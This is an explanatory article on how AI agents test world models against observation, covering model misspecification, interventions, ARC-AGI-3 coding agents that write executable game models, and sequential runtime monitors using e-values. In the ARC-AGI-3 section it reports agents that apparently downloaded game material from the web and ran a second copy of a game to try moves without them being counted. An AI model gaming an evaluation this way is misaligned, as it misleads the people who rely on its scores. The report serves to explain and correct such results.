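# How AI agents can test their own world models against observation and action

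## What a world model is and what it means to test one

A world model is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state of a system, given its present state and an action. An agent can use one to compare the likely results of several actions before it takes any of them. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry working models of the physical world in their minds and try out actions on them. Around 1990 the computer scientist Richard Sutton built the idea into Dyna, a program design that combines acting, learning a model and planning in one cycle. The term now covers video generators, robot controllers and much else. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) found no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict.

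The definition above comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from the results of their actions. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) write the true behaviour of an environment as P(s' | s, a), the probability that state s' follows when the agent takes action a in state s. Any approximation of that function with a bounded error counts as a world model, whether it is a set of equations, a program or a neural network. A policy does not count, because it selects an action for each state without predicting the consequences.

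An agent may nevertheless have a world model that nobody built into it. Richens and colleagues proved this for environments with fixed rules and finitely many states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another. Suppose an agent can carry out chains of up to n sub-goals, and its chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable. Then anyone who can set it goals and watch its choices can work out each transition probability P to within √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). For a flawless agent (δ = 0) and chains of 51 sub-goals, that margin is 0.1 when P is 0.5, and 0.02 when P is 0.01, which is twice the probability itself. An agent can therefore do very well at long tasks and still have a poor estimate of how often a rare accident happens.

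Most real agents also observe only part of the state. For example, a thermometer measures the temperature of the air in a room but not the heat stored in the walls. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field's safety research, therefore describes a model that predicts from an internal state, which the agent computes from its past observations and actions.

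### A heated room

Take a room with an electric heater. Call the indoor temperature T, the outdoor temperature T_out and the heater setting u, and suppose that the agent's model of the room is

T_next = T + 0.5u − 0.1(T − T_out) + noise,

where the noise averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees. Each unit on the heater adds half a degree per time step, and the room loses a tenth of the gap between inside and outside. At 20 degrees indoors and 10 outdoors, with the heater at 2, the room gains one degree and loses one, so the model predicts 20 again. If the noise follows a bell curve, about 95 readings in 100 should fall between 19.6 and 20.4. The difference between the prediction and the reading is the prediction error.

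The numbers 0.5 and 0.1 are parameters, which can be adjusted to fit data without changing the model's form. If the room cools a little faster than predicted, changing 0.1 to 0.12 may correct the model. The form rests on structural assumptions about which variables exist, which affect which, and by what kind of law. No parameter setting can remove these assumptions. Here they include that heating is proportional to u and that the room loses heat only in proportion to the difference between the inside and outside temperatures.

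Now suppose someone keeps a window open half the time, and an open window raises the loss rate from 0.1 to 0.3. The model has no variable for the window, so fitting it to the mixed record gives a loss rate of about 0.2, and it predicts 19 degrees in the situation above. The room goes to 20 with the window shut and to 18 with it open. The model's predictions are right on average, but each is off by a degree, which is five times the noise. Such a model is called misspecified, meaning that a false structural assumption makes it wrong for every value of its parameters. The gap between reality and the model at its best parameter values is called the model discrepancy.

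Early models of the ozone layer had this kind of fault. *Models in the Geosciences* (Bokulich and Oreskes, 2017) recounts that atmospheric chemists understood reactions between gases far better than reactions that also involve solids or liquids, and thought the second kind unimportant. They left those reactions out of their models, which amounts to including them with a strength of zero. The models drastically under-predicted the rate of ozone loss that led to the Antarctic ozone hole, which scientists discovered in 1985.

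### Once round the loop

An agent that tests its own model repeats a cycle of seven steps. In the heated room they might go as follows.

1. Build: choose a structure for the model and fit its parameters to past records of the room.
2. Predict: record, before acting, what the model predicts for the chosen action, here 20 degrees give or take 0.4.
3. Act: set the heater to 2.
4. Compare: read the thermometer. It shows 18.2, a prediction error of −1.8 degrees, or nine standard deviations of the noise. (Less glaring errors call for a statistical test.)
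5. Diagnose: work out what could have produced the error, such as a wrong loss rate, an open window or a bad thermometer.
6. Revise: change the parameter, add a variable for the window, or replace the thermometer.
7. Decide: settle which actions the model can now support.

The last step can include precautions for when the model is in use. While the system operates, a program called a runtime monitor checks whether observations still agree with the model. If they stop agreeing, a simple, conservative fallback controller takes over, for instance one that holds the heater at a low fixed setting.

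Statisticians call the core of this cycle Box's loop, after a 1962 paper by George Box and William Hunter. They fit a model, look for differences between data simulated from it and the real data, and build a better model. *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models* (2024) automated those steps with language models, which write each candidate model as a program. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents also run psychology experiments on people online. After each experiment, a critic agent looks for faults in the best current model and other agents propose six new models, for up to five rounds.

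*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) adds a check for cases where every candidate model is wrong. The agent keeps a pool of models, weights them by how well they explain the data, and picks experiments for which their predictions differ. Reweighting only moves probability among models already in the pool, so when even the best one predicts badly, the agent prompts a language model for new structures.

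### Observing and intervening

An intervention is an action that sets a variable's value instead of just observing it. The economist Milton Friedman used a thermostat to show how much the difference matters. As *Milton Friedman's Thermostat Analogy* (2019) retells it, a house with a good thermostat uses more energy as the weather gets colder, but its indoor temperature stays constant and so correlates with neither energy use nor the weather. Someone who had only the records could conclude that heating does not warm the house.

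In the heated room one can see exactly why the records mislead. Suppose the thermostat sets u = 0.2(20 − T_out), just enough to balance the loss at 20 degrees. Putting this into the model gives

T_next = T − 0.1(T − 20) + noise,

and both the heater and the weather have dropped out. A rival model in which neither has any effect, and the room simply drifts towards 20 degrees by itself, fits such records equally well, however long they run. Switching the heater off when it is 20 degrees inside and 0 outside separates the two at once: the original model predicts 18 and the rival predicts 20, a difference of ten standard deviations of the noise.

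A parameter or structure is identifiable if enough data of the kind available could determine it. Murphy notes that models with hidden variables are typically not identifiable from observation alone.

Records can sometimes substitute for an experiment, however. In *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021), an exercise by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, a householder adjusts the heating and cooling each morning with small random errors. These errors act as small interventions, so a regression of indoor temperature on outdoor temperature and the control setting recovers the true effect of each. The method depends on a record of everything that influenced the setting. If the householder also turned up the heater whenever a window was open, and nobody recorded the open windows, the regression would underestimate the heater's effect.

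### Checking the program and checking the model

A prediction can also fail because the program does not compute what its author intended. The US National Academies' *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) defines code verification as determining whether a program correctly implements the intended algorithms. This check needs no measurements. With constant settings and the noise switched off, the room model has an exact solution. The temperature after n steps is T* + 0.9ⁿ(T₀ − T*), where T₀ is the starting temperature and T* = T_out + 5u. If the room starts at 15 degrees, with 10 degrees outdoors and the heater at 2, the temperature after ten steps is 18.26 degrees. A program that prints a different number has a bug, such as a plus sign where there should be a minus.

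If the program prints 18.26, the check shows only that it implements the equation. With the window open, the real room would be at about 13.4 degrees by then, and only measurements of the room can expose that error. Engineers usually call the comparison with measurements "validation".

### What a test can show

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, object to the words "verification" and "validation" for models of nature. They accept that one can verify a piece of mathematics or an algorithm. Verifying a groundwater model, however, would mean showing that it is true, and they argue that no amount of agreement with observations can show that. Government bodies were then relying on such models to assess a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

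Part of their argument is logical. Suppose a colleague promises to stay at home and work if it rains. Finding her at home does not show that it is raining, since she may have stayed in for another reason. Similarly, a model can correctly predict an observation and still be false. A different model might have given the same number, or two errors might have cancelled. For example, at 20 degrees indoors and 10 outdoors with the heater at 2, the rates 0.6 and 0.12 give the same prediction as 0.5 and 0.1. The rest concerns open systems. Proof is possible in a closed system, where one can establish every component independently. A model of a natural system needs inputs that nobody has measured completely, and the measurements rest on assumptions about instruments and scale.

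A model can still be confirmed, but confirmation is always partial and grows with the number and variety of successful predictions. Oreskes and colleagues describe a common way of overstating it. A modeller divides the data in two, tunes the model on one half, checks it against the other, finds a poor match and tunes it again. The second half has then become part of the tuning data, so a match with it no longer tests the model. They also cite a review of five studies that compared the forecasts of groundwater models with what later happened. None of the models had predicted accurately, typically because their structure was wrong or because conditions changed in ways the modellers had not foreseen.

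The authors say the logical point holds for every scientific hypothesis, so it cannot help anyone choose between a good model and a bad one. The point about open systems and the record of failed forecasts matter more in practice. The authors expected economic and artificial intelligence models to have the same difficulty.

A failed prediction shows that something is wrong, but it doesn't show what, as the French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out early in the twentieth century. No hypothesis yields a prediction by itself. To predict 20 degrees, the agent needs the equation and its parameters, and it must also assume that the thermometer is accurate, that the heater delivers what its dial shows, and that the program has no bug. If all these together imply 20 and the thermometer reads 18.2, at least one of them is false. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point to every kind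 of knowledge, and it is now called the Duhem-Quine problem.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses two planets to illustrate that a failed prediction does not show which assumption is wrong. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit did not fit the predictions either, and astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan. But Vulcan did not exist. The mechanics was at fault, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained the orbit.

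The astronomers could not tell from the misfit alone which case they were in. They needed another observation, and each proposed planet gave them somewhere to look. An agent can likewise test one assumption while holding the others fixed, for example by putting a second thermometer in the room or checking the window. Each check relies on assumptions of its own, so these checks narrow down which assumption might be wrong without proving which one is.

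### Adequacy for a purpose

Most decisions do not need a true model. Parker makes this point in *Model Evaluation* (2020), in reply to Oreskes and colleagues. Modellers usually know from the start that some of their assumptions are false, because they simplified on purpose, so Parker sees little sense in trying to confirm the model as a whole. One can instead test whether it is adequate for a purpose. In Parker's main definition, a model is adequate if its user is very likely to achieve the purpose in a given type of use, which includes the user, the method and the circumstances. The room model with its one-degree error is good enough to keep people comfortable between 18 and 22 degrees, provided the agent reads the thermometer and resets the heater at every step. It is not good enough for a medicine store that must stay within half a degree. Similarly, *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?*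 (2022) examines climate scientists' decision to exclude some models, or give them less weight, when estimating future warming but not when estimating certain other variables.

Sometimes one can test a model's adequacy directly, by using it for its purpose many times and counting the successes. When a failure would be disastrous, the evidence has to be indirect. Parker's example is a model of how radioactive material would spread after a breach at a local reactor. Evaluators can test it on other materials in other places, but success gives only weak support if the terrain there is simpler than the terrain around the reactor.

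Oreskes and colleagues had already objected to the word "adequate". Some modellers at Yucca Mountain counted a model as adequate if it served to show compliance with federal regulations, which leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses an example from microbiome research to argue that adequacy for a purpose can be a poor standard when the people who generate data are not the people who use them. An agent that takes over a model built for another job is in a similar position. Neither objection makes truth the standard again, but both mean that someone has to state the purpose before the test, including the error it can tolerate and the conditions it covers, and be able to defend that choice.

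Planning with a model creates its own danger, because a planner searches for actions that look good in the model, and an action can look good because the model is wrong about it. Wang and colleagues warn that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically, so predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety. Suppose that the heater gives no extra heat above setting 4, but nobody has ever turned it higher, so the model matches every record. The model predicts that setting 10 will add five degrees per step, so a planner told to save energy on a freezing night leaves the heater off until shortly before morning. The real heater adds at most two degrees per step, and the room is still cold when people wake up.

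## Building a model in a form that can be tested

The form of a model affects which of its faults people, or the agent itself, can find before it fails in use. The planner that left the heater off relied on a prediction of five degrees of warming per step at setting 10. Anyone who read the model could have caught the fault beforehand, because the term 0.5u has no upper limit and every real heater does. A neural network that made the same predictions would have no such term to read.

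### Equations, networks and programs

To build a model from equations, someone chooses the variables and the law, usually from known physics or economics, and a fitting procedure finds the parameter values that best match the data. Each parameter stands for a real quantity, so one can check it separately. The room's loss rate of 0.1 should roughly agree with a calculation from the area and insulation of the walls, and it cannot be negative. A fault in the model's structure may show up as a parameter whose best-fitting value changes from one dataset to another. In the example of the unrecorded window, the best-fitting loss rate is about 0.2 in a month when the window is open half the time and about 0.12 when it is open a tenth of the time, although the walls are the same.

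A neural network is a function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error on recorded transitions. Networks are the usual choice when the input is video because nobody needs to know the law in advance. But no single weight represents heat loss, so the main way to test a network is to give it situations and compare its outputs with what happens. Richens and colleagues describe another method, in which researchers train a second model to read features of the world from the network's internal activity. With this method, it can be unclear whether the knowledge was already in the network or came from the second model.

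A network tends to fail in situations unlike its training data and in long predictions, where errors build up. If each step has an independent chance ε of going wrong, a prediction is still exact after t steps with probability (1 − ε)ᵗ. With a 2% chance of error per step, this probability is 67% after 20 steps and 13% after 100.

A program can hold rules that do not fit neatly into one equation, such as "if the window is open, use a loss rate of 0.3". A language model can write such a program from a description or from records, and people can read, run and edit each rule separately. If the output departs from the record at a particular step, they can trace the fault to specific lines. However, a wrong rule may go unnoticed until something triggers it, as a mistake in the open-window rule has no effect while the window stays shut.

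*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) compared these forms on three small simulated worlds, including a triage queue. A language model wrote programs that, after passing automated checks, reproduced all 24 test runs of 20 steps exactly. A language model that directly predicted each next state completed none of them. On questions far outside the range of the training data, the programs were always right, and a network trained on 10,000 transitions was always wrong. But the comparison favoured programs because each world was itself a short program and the language model received its rules in plain words. Schwoebel and colleagues limit their claim to worlds whose rules someone can write down.

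### An agent that works out the rules of a game

The task is harder when the agent has to discover the rules. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark launched in March 2026, consists of small puzzle games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has to find out what the controls do, how the game responds and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions the player takes on each completed level with a human baseline. Every experiment in the game therefore lowers the score, unlike trying out moves in a model of the game.

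Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, built an agent for these games that works as follows.

1. Start: a control script opens the game and passes the first frame to Codex, an OpenAI agent that writes and runs code. Its folder holds three template files: one for the rules of change, one for converting between the game's state and its picture, and one for a planner.
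2. Write: the agent makes some moves and fills in the files with Python code that would produce what it saw.
3. Check: a verifier program replays every recorded attempt in the model and compares the predicted frames with the recorded ones.
4. Simplify: the control script repeatedly prompts the agent to replace special cases with shared rules, without breaking the match.
5. Plan: the agent searches inside the model for moves that complete the level. Another verifier checks that the planner can still win, in the model, the levels already completed.
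6. Act: an executor program plays the planned moves in the real game one at a time. At the first difference between the predicted and observed frames it stops and saves the evidence, and the agent returns to step 2.

If a 30-move plan depends on a false rule that matters at move 4, the agent loses four moves instead of 30. However, the agent could still bypass the executor and send moves to the game directly, and only its instructions required it to treat a mismatch as an error to fix before continuing. Exact comparison also depends on the games being deterministic. In the heated room, noise shifts every reading, so even a perfect model would fail an exact comparison.

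With GPT-5.5 as its language model, the agent solved 15 of the 25 public games and had a mean score of 58.12%. With GPT-5.4 it solved 8 and scored 41.29%. It played each game once. GPT-5.5 did not do better on every game. On one, it scored 57.80% while GPT-5.4 scored 100%, and on another it used 1,586 actions without completing the first level. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes settled on a wrong model of a game too early and kept refining it instead of considering others.

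In some earlier runs, one agent appears to have downloaded material about its game from the web, and another appears to have started a second copy of the game to try out moves without having them counted. A second copy of the game is a perfect world model, so a score earned with one doesn't show how good the agent's own model is. Rodionov blocked both methods and discarded the results.

### Why the simpler program

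A program can pass the replay check without containing any rule. Suppose the record holds 40 moves, in which a block always shifts one cell in the chosen direction unless a wall is in the way. A program with that rule reproduces the record. A program that only lists the 40 frames and what followed each also reproduces it, but it can't predict what follows any other frame.

The principle of minimum description length gives a way to choose between them. It favours the model M that minimises

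L(M) + L(D | M),

where L(M) is the length of the model in bits and L(D | M) is the number of extra bits needed to reproduce the data D with the model's help. Both programs reproduce the record exactly, so the second term is zero for each. The list loses on the first term because it grows with every new frame, while the rule stays the same length.

A counting argument shows why the shorter program is also more likely to predict well. A program that is wrong in at least a tenth of situations has a chance of at most 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶, of matching 1,000 independent observations by luck. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ programs shorter than 100 bits, so the chance that even one program this inaccurate is among them and matches all the observations is below one in a thousand trillion. For programs of up to 1,000 bits, the same calculation gives no useful limit because there are so many of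 them. Matching all the observations is therefore strong evidence that a short program predicts well, but may be no evidence that a long one does.

The argument assumes that future situations resemble past ones. If nobody opened the window while the agent was collecting records, the simplest program that fits those records does not include the window. A new level of a game can also contain objects the agent has never seen.

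Rodionov's agent uses prompts to simplify as a rough substitute for calculating description lengths. A later version lets the agent patch a visual detail it cannot explain, but the verifier reports each patch as a warning that a rule may be missing.

### What the written model and the checks add

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four versions of the agent on the same 25 games to find out which parts of the design mattered. The first kept only a written description of the game, though it could still run short pieces of code. The others added, in turn, a persistent program, the prompts to simplify, and the replay check with its templates. The table gives mean scores in per cent. The runs with GPT-5.6 Sol used a slightly updated agent and tested only two of the versions.

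| Language model and reasoning effort | Text only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.34 | – | – | 98.97 |
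| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 95.97 | – | – | 98.77 |

The checked version came first in every row, beating plain text by between about 2 and 13 points. In the four main comparisons it also used roughly two to three times as many tokens, weighted by price. Writing a program without checking it often made results worse. Simplifying helped except in the weakest setting, perhaps because that agent was rearranging a model that was still wrong. Using a better language model usually made more difference than any of these changes. Since the checked version also received ready-made templates, Rodionov does not credit its lead to the replay check alone. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games were public, so the games may have been in their training data.

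Other agents built on the same idea have scored well on the public games. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 85.1% with a system that revises its model only when a prediction doesn't match an observation. *Twin* (2026), which enforces the replay check instead of just recommending it, scored 93.3% with a language model that scores 7.8% when it plays directly. Its worst result came on a game with a hidden countdown, where it spent 647 of its 701 actions on one level because it had to use real actions to test each guess about the right order of moves.

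*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) reached 84.3% with GPT-5.5 and 78.4% with Claude Opus 4.8. Its agent also keeps a tally of which actions it has tried on which kinds of object, and with what results. Without the tally, the Claude version fell to 58.2%. In the nine games where the two versions completed different numbers of levels, the weaker one still modelled 96.4% of the effects it saw, but it saw only 449 effects, compared with 920 for the other, and so missed information it needed.

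### Valid models and faithful ones

A language model can also write a world model from a description, before there are any records to replay. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) examines 410 world models that five language models wrote from descriptions of games and social situations. Each world model sets out the players, the possible states and actions, the probability of each result, and what each player can observe.

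The researchers wrote reference models for nine simple games. Of 135 generated game models, 134 passed mechanical checks, such as whether the program runs and whether the probabilities of the possible results add up to one. Only 28 matched the reference model for their game. Average agreement was 0.366 on a 0-to-1 measure that penalises both missing and added structure.

A model is valid if it runs and is internally consistent, and faithful if it represents the situation it is supposed to represent. For example, a program in which a heater cools the room can be valid, but it is not faithful to how a real heater works.

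On the games, the usual error was adding things. All 27 world models that Claude Opus 5 wrote were valid, but only one matched its reference. For a bidding game with two levels of bid, it wrote a model with four, although the case explicitly excluded invented bids, and the model grew to 101 states. A planner using that model could choose a bid that does not exist. In the more open-ended situations, four of the five language models mostly left things out. A planner cannot account for harm to a person its world model omits.

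Some of the 106 valid models that missed the reference are still good, because a model loses marks for splitting one state into two even if its predictions are the same. Agreement also varied more between games than between language models, which suggests that some descriptions allow several reasonable models. Djaffal and colleagues did not test whether the differences led to worse plans, and they ran the language models with reasoning switched off for the games. Still, other automated checks would not have separated good models from bad. A checklist of required and forbidden content passed all 135 game models, including the one with the invented bids.

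Schwoebel and colleagues found a similar gap between passing checks and being correct. A program passes their checks if it runs and never breaks certain declared conditions. When a small language model wrote the programs, every program passed, but none had all its rules right. Even a mathematical proof that a program meets its conditions does not show that those conditions describe the world. Replaying records does test whether a program matches the world, but only in situations that the records cover.

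### Agents with no explicit model

Some of the strongest game-playing agents do not depend on a written model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports that Astra scored 99.9% on a semi-private set of games when the test software preserved its internal reasoning between requests. When Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, its best score was 62.7%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% when its reasoning was preserved. Astra expresses game mechanics as compact logical rules, but outsiders cannot read the preserved reasoning, so they cannot replay it against a record. By contrast, the agent described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) keeps its confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses in ordinary files. It scored 75.56% on a competition's public leaderboard, running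 without internet access on a single graphics processor.

An agent trained purely by trial and error may have only a policy, with no written rules or predictions that could be checked against measurements. The theorem of Richens and colleagues applies to such agents too, and its proof shows how to recover a model from their choices.

Suppose an old heater fails to light three times in ten, and we want to find out whether the agent's behaviour reflects that. We give the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways: press the switch 50 times and get at most k failures, or press it 50 times and get more than k. Its first move commits it to one of them. The second option has the better chance when k is 14, at 55%, but the first does when k is 15, at 57%. A flawless agent therefore changes its choice between k = 14 and k = 15, and from that change we can estimate a failure rate close to 15/50,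 or 0.3, without asking the agent for a probability.

A fallible agent can give the wrong answer only where the two chances are close. If it always achieves at least three quarters of the best possible chance of success, it can err at 14 or 15 but not at 13 or 16, where the wrong choice would roughly halve its chance.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error of the recovered model shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals the agents could handle well. This held even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption.

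So an agent trained without a model still has to learn how the world works. One can test the recovered probabilities like those of any other model, although the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses them to plan.

The result does not cover every agent. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next step while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. A thermostat is roughly such an agent, since it can switch the heater on at the right moments without containing any estimate of how fast the room warms. Success at a single goal is not enough either, because the method needs success at a series of goals for each probability, and an environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 probabilities. The theorem also requires that every state can be reached from every other, which excludes irreversible accidents such as a house fire.

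## Comparing predictions with what happens

A noisy system almost never does exactly what a model predicts, so an agent needs a rule for deciding which errors are evidence against the model. The rule has to compare each error with the errors that noise alone would produce. In the heated room, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees, a reading 1.8 degrees below the prediction is clearly not noise, but most faults are harder to distinguish from noise.

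### From an error to an alarm

Suppose a draught cools the room by an extra 0.1 degrees in every step and the model leaves it out. Dividing each prediction error by its standard deviation, 0.2 degrees, gives a standardised error, which has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one if the model is right. The draught shifts the mean to −0.5. An alarm triggered by any standardised error above 3 or below −3 would go off in 0.27% of steps without the draught and 0.64% with it, so a single reading gives the agent almost no evidence of whether there is a draught.

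Adding up the errors helps, because the draught always pushes the same way while the noise partly cancels. After n steps the draught has added 0.1n degrees to the sum, and the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 0.2√n. The test statistic is the sum divided by that standard deviation, so its average size is

0.1n / (0.2√n) = 0.5√n.

The statistic's expected value is 0.5 after one step and reaches 3 after 36 steps. Even then, noise keeps the statistic below 3 half the time. The table shows how raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed faults.

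| Threshold | False alarms if the model is right | Draught missed after 36 steps | Draught missed after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 50% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 0.006% | 84% | 16% |

Raising the threshold always reduces false alarms but increases missed faults, and only more data reduces both. The right threshold depends on how much harm each mistake does. A needless switch to the fallback controller may waste a little heat, while a missed draught could spoil a store of medicine.

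With enough data, the same statistic also detects errors too small to matter. An unmodelled loss of 0.02 degrees per step brings the statistic's average to 3 after 900 steps, although the loss would matter for few uses of the room. An agent can avoid flagging such errors by fixing a tolerance in advance and testing whether the error exceeds it.

Researchers often compare monitors by their AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For the draught, it is 0.64 with one reading and 0.98 with the sum of 36 readings. The AUC does not show how many false alarms a monitor would raise at the threshold someone sets.

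### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

The percentages in the table apply to a single check at a time chosen in advance. A monitor usually checks after every step and raises the alarm the first time the statistic crosses the threshold. With a threshold of 1.96, a correct model has a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm at a single check. The chance of at least one false alarm rises to 14% after five checks, 37% after 100 and 53% after 1,000.

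The chance of a false alarm keeps growing because each doubling of the record adds as much noise as it already held, giving the statistic another opportunity to cross the threshold. Ramdas and Wang (2024) point out in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* that for most common tests a false alarm eventually becomes certain. The problem also appears in records of realistic length. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) simulated online experiments with no real effect and found more than twice the intended rate of false alarms by 10,000 observations, even under one of the more careful stopping rules.

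A stricter threshold can compensate if the number of checks is known. Dividing the 5% equally among 1,000 checks gives a threshold of about 4.06. But the stricter threshold makes faults harder to detect from the start and offers no protection after the thousandth check.

### Betting against the model

With a sequential test based on betting, an agent doesn't have to decide in advance how many checks to run. Suppose a gambler starts with one unit of money and at every step stakes all of it on a bet about the next reading. Each bet multiplies the gambler's money by a number that is never negative and that averages at most 1 if the model is right. Statisticians call such a number an e-value. If the average is exactly 1 at every step, the gambler's money over time is a test martingale.

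If the model is right, the gambler cannot expect to get rich. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, states that the chance of the total ever reaching 1/α is then at most α. An agent that raises an alarm when the total reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often it checks the total and whenever it stops.

For noise that follows a bell curve, Ramdas and Wang give the total after n steps as

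Mₙ = exp(μSₙ − nμ²/2),

where Sₙ is the sum of the standardised errors and μ is the shift the gambler bets on. To look for the draught, count an error as positive when the room is colder than predicted, and set μ to 0.5. A standardised error of x then multiplies the total by exp(0.5x − 0.125). A run of six readings might go like this.

| Step | Degrees below prediction | Standardised error | Multiplier | Total |
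|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 2 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.13 | 2.12 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.88 | 1.87 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.45 | 2.72 |

A total of 2.72 is well below 20, so the agent carries on. While the draught lasts, the logarithm of the total grows by 0.125 per step on average, so the total typically reaches 20 after about 24 steps.

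Checking at every step can delay detection. A single check for cold errors with a threshold of 3 has a false-alarm rate of 0.135% and, at step 36, catches the draught half the time. To match that rate over an unlimited run, the gambler needs a total of 741, which typically takes about 53 steps. But a sequential test can also save time. Ramdas and Wang compare two ways of telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, with a 5% chance of each kind of mistake. A fixed-length test needs 280 tosses, while a test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough either way needs about 138 on average if the coin is fair and 139 if it is not.

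Ville's inequality limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the gambler will detect a shift. If the true shift is only half of μ, the logarithm of the total does not grow on average. The gambler can hedge by splitting the money among several values of μ, and the combined total still obeys the same inequality. With ten equal shares, the best bet has to grow by ten times as large a factor to raise the alarm by itself, which delays the alarm for the draught by at most about 18 steps.

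The total also shrinks while the model is right. After 100 quiet steps it is typically about 0.000004, and if the draught starts then, the gambler needs another 100 steps to get back to 1. Restarting the test regularly shortens this delay, but the limit on false alarms then applies to each run separately, so 100 runs at a 5% level could produce five false alarms on average. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) restarts its test at the beginning of each episode. The test monitors a function that gives every state a risk score, which should never rise on average. Evidence builds up when small rises persist, but an isolated jump has little lasting effect.

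*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) builds a tolerance into the bets. In its example, an agent moves left or right along a line of cells. The model gives each intended move a 65% to 85% chance of success. In reality, wind raises the chance to 95% for moves to the right and lowers it to 55% for moves to the left. Suppose a bet on a move to the right multiplies the total by 1.1 if the move succeeds and by 0.4 if the agent slips. The bet is fair because even at 85% its average payoff is 0.995. In the wind, it brings the total to 20 after about 67 moves to the right. A bet that pays 1/0.85 for success and nothing for a slip has a higher average payoff in the wind, but the first slip reduces the total to zero. A good bet therefore makes the logarithm of the total grow quickly.

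A real monitor has to learn about the wind from the record. When the agent chose left 90% of the time, a reference monitor that knew the true chances raised the alarm after about 130 steps on average. A monitor that learned the chances separately for every cell and action took about 2,100 steps. Another that used the positions of the cells took about 350, because it could combine evidence from the whole line.

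Kurečka and colleagues tested 925 simulated cases, in which the faults were altered transition probabilities or an unmodelled wind. Their general-purpose monitor kept false alarms below 5% in every case where the model was right. It missed 5.0% of the runs in which the reference monitor raised an alarm, compared with 15.8% and 21.5% for two older designs.

### Patterns in the errors

If a model captures everything predictable about a system, its one-step errors are pure noise. They average zero, and nobody can forecast the next one from earlier errors, the state or the action. The draught biases the errors, so their average is no longer zero.

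Other faults leave the average error at zero. In the room whose window is open half the time, the fitted model is always a degree too low or too high. If someone opens or closes the window every 20 steps, the errors cancel over the whole record but come in runs of 20 with the same sign.

A whiteness test detects such runs by measuring how strongly each error correlates with earlier ones. If the model is sound, the correlation between successive errors over 256 readings has a standard deviation of about 1/√256, or 0.0625. *Adaptive Control* (2024) uses a 3% significance level, at which the correlation should lie between −0.136 and 0.136. In the room with the window, it is about 0.87.

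Errors can also depend on the action. If the heater gives no extra heat above setting 4, the errors look like noise up to that setting, then average −1 degree at setting 6 and −3 degrees at setting 10. A plot of error against setting shows this pattern if the record includes settings above 4. *An efficient Bayesian experimental calibration of dynamic thermal models* (2019) recommends checking the errors against past inputs, then testing the model on separate data with new inputs.

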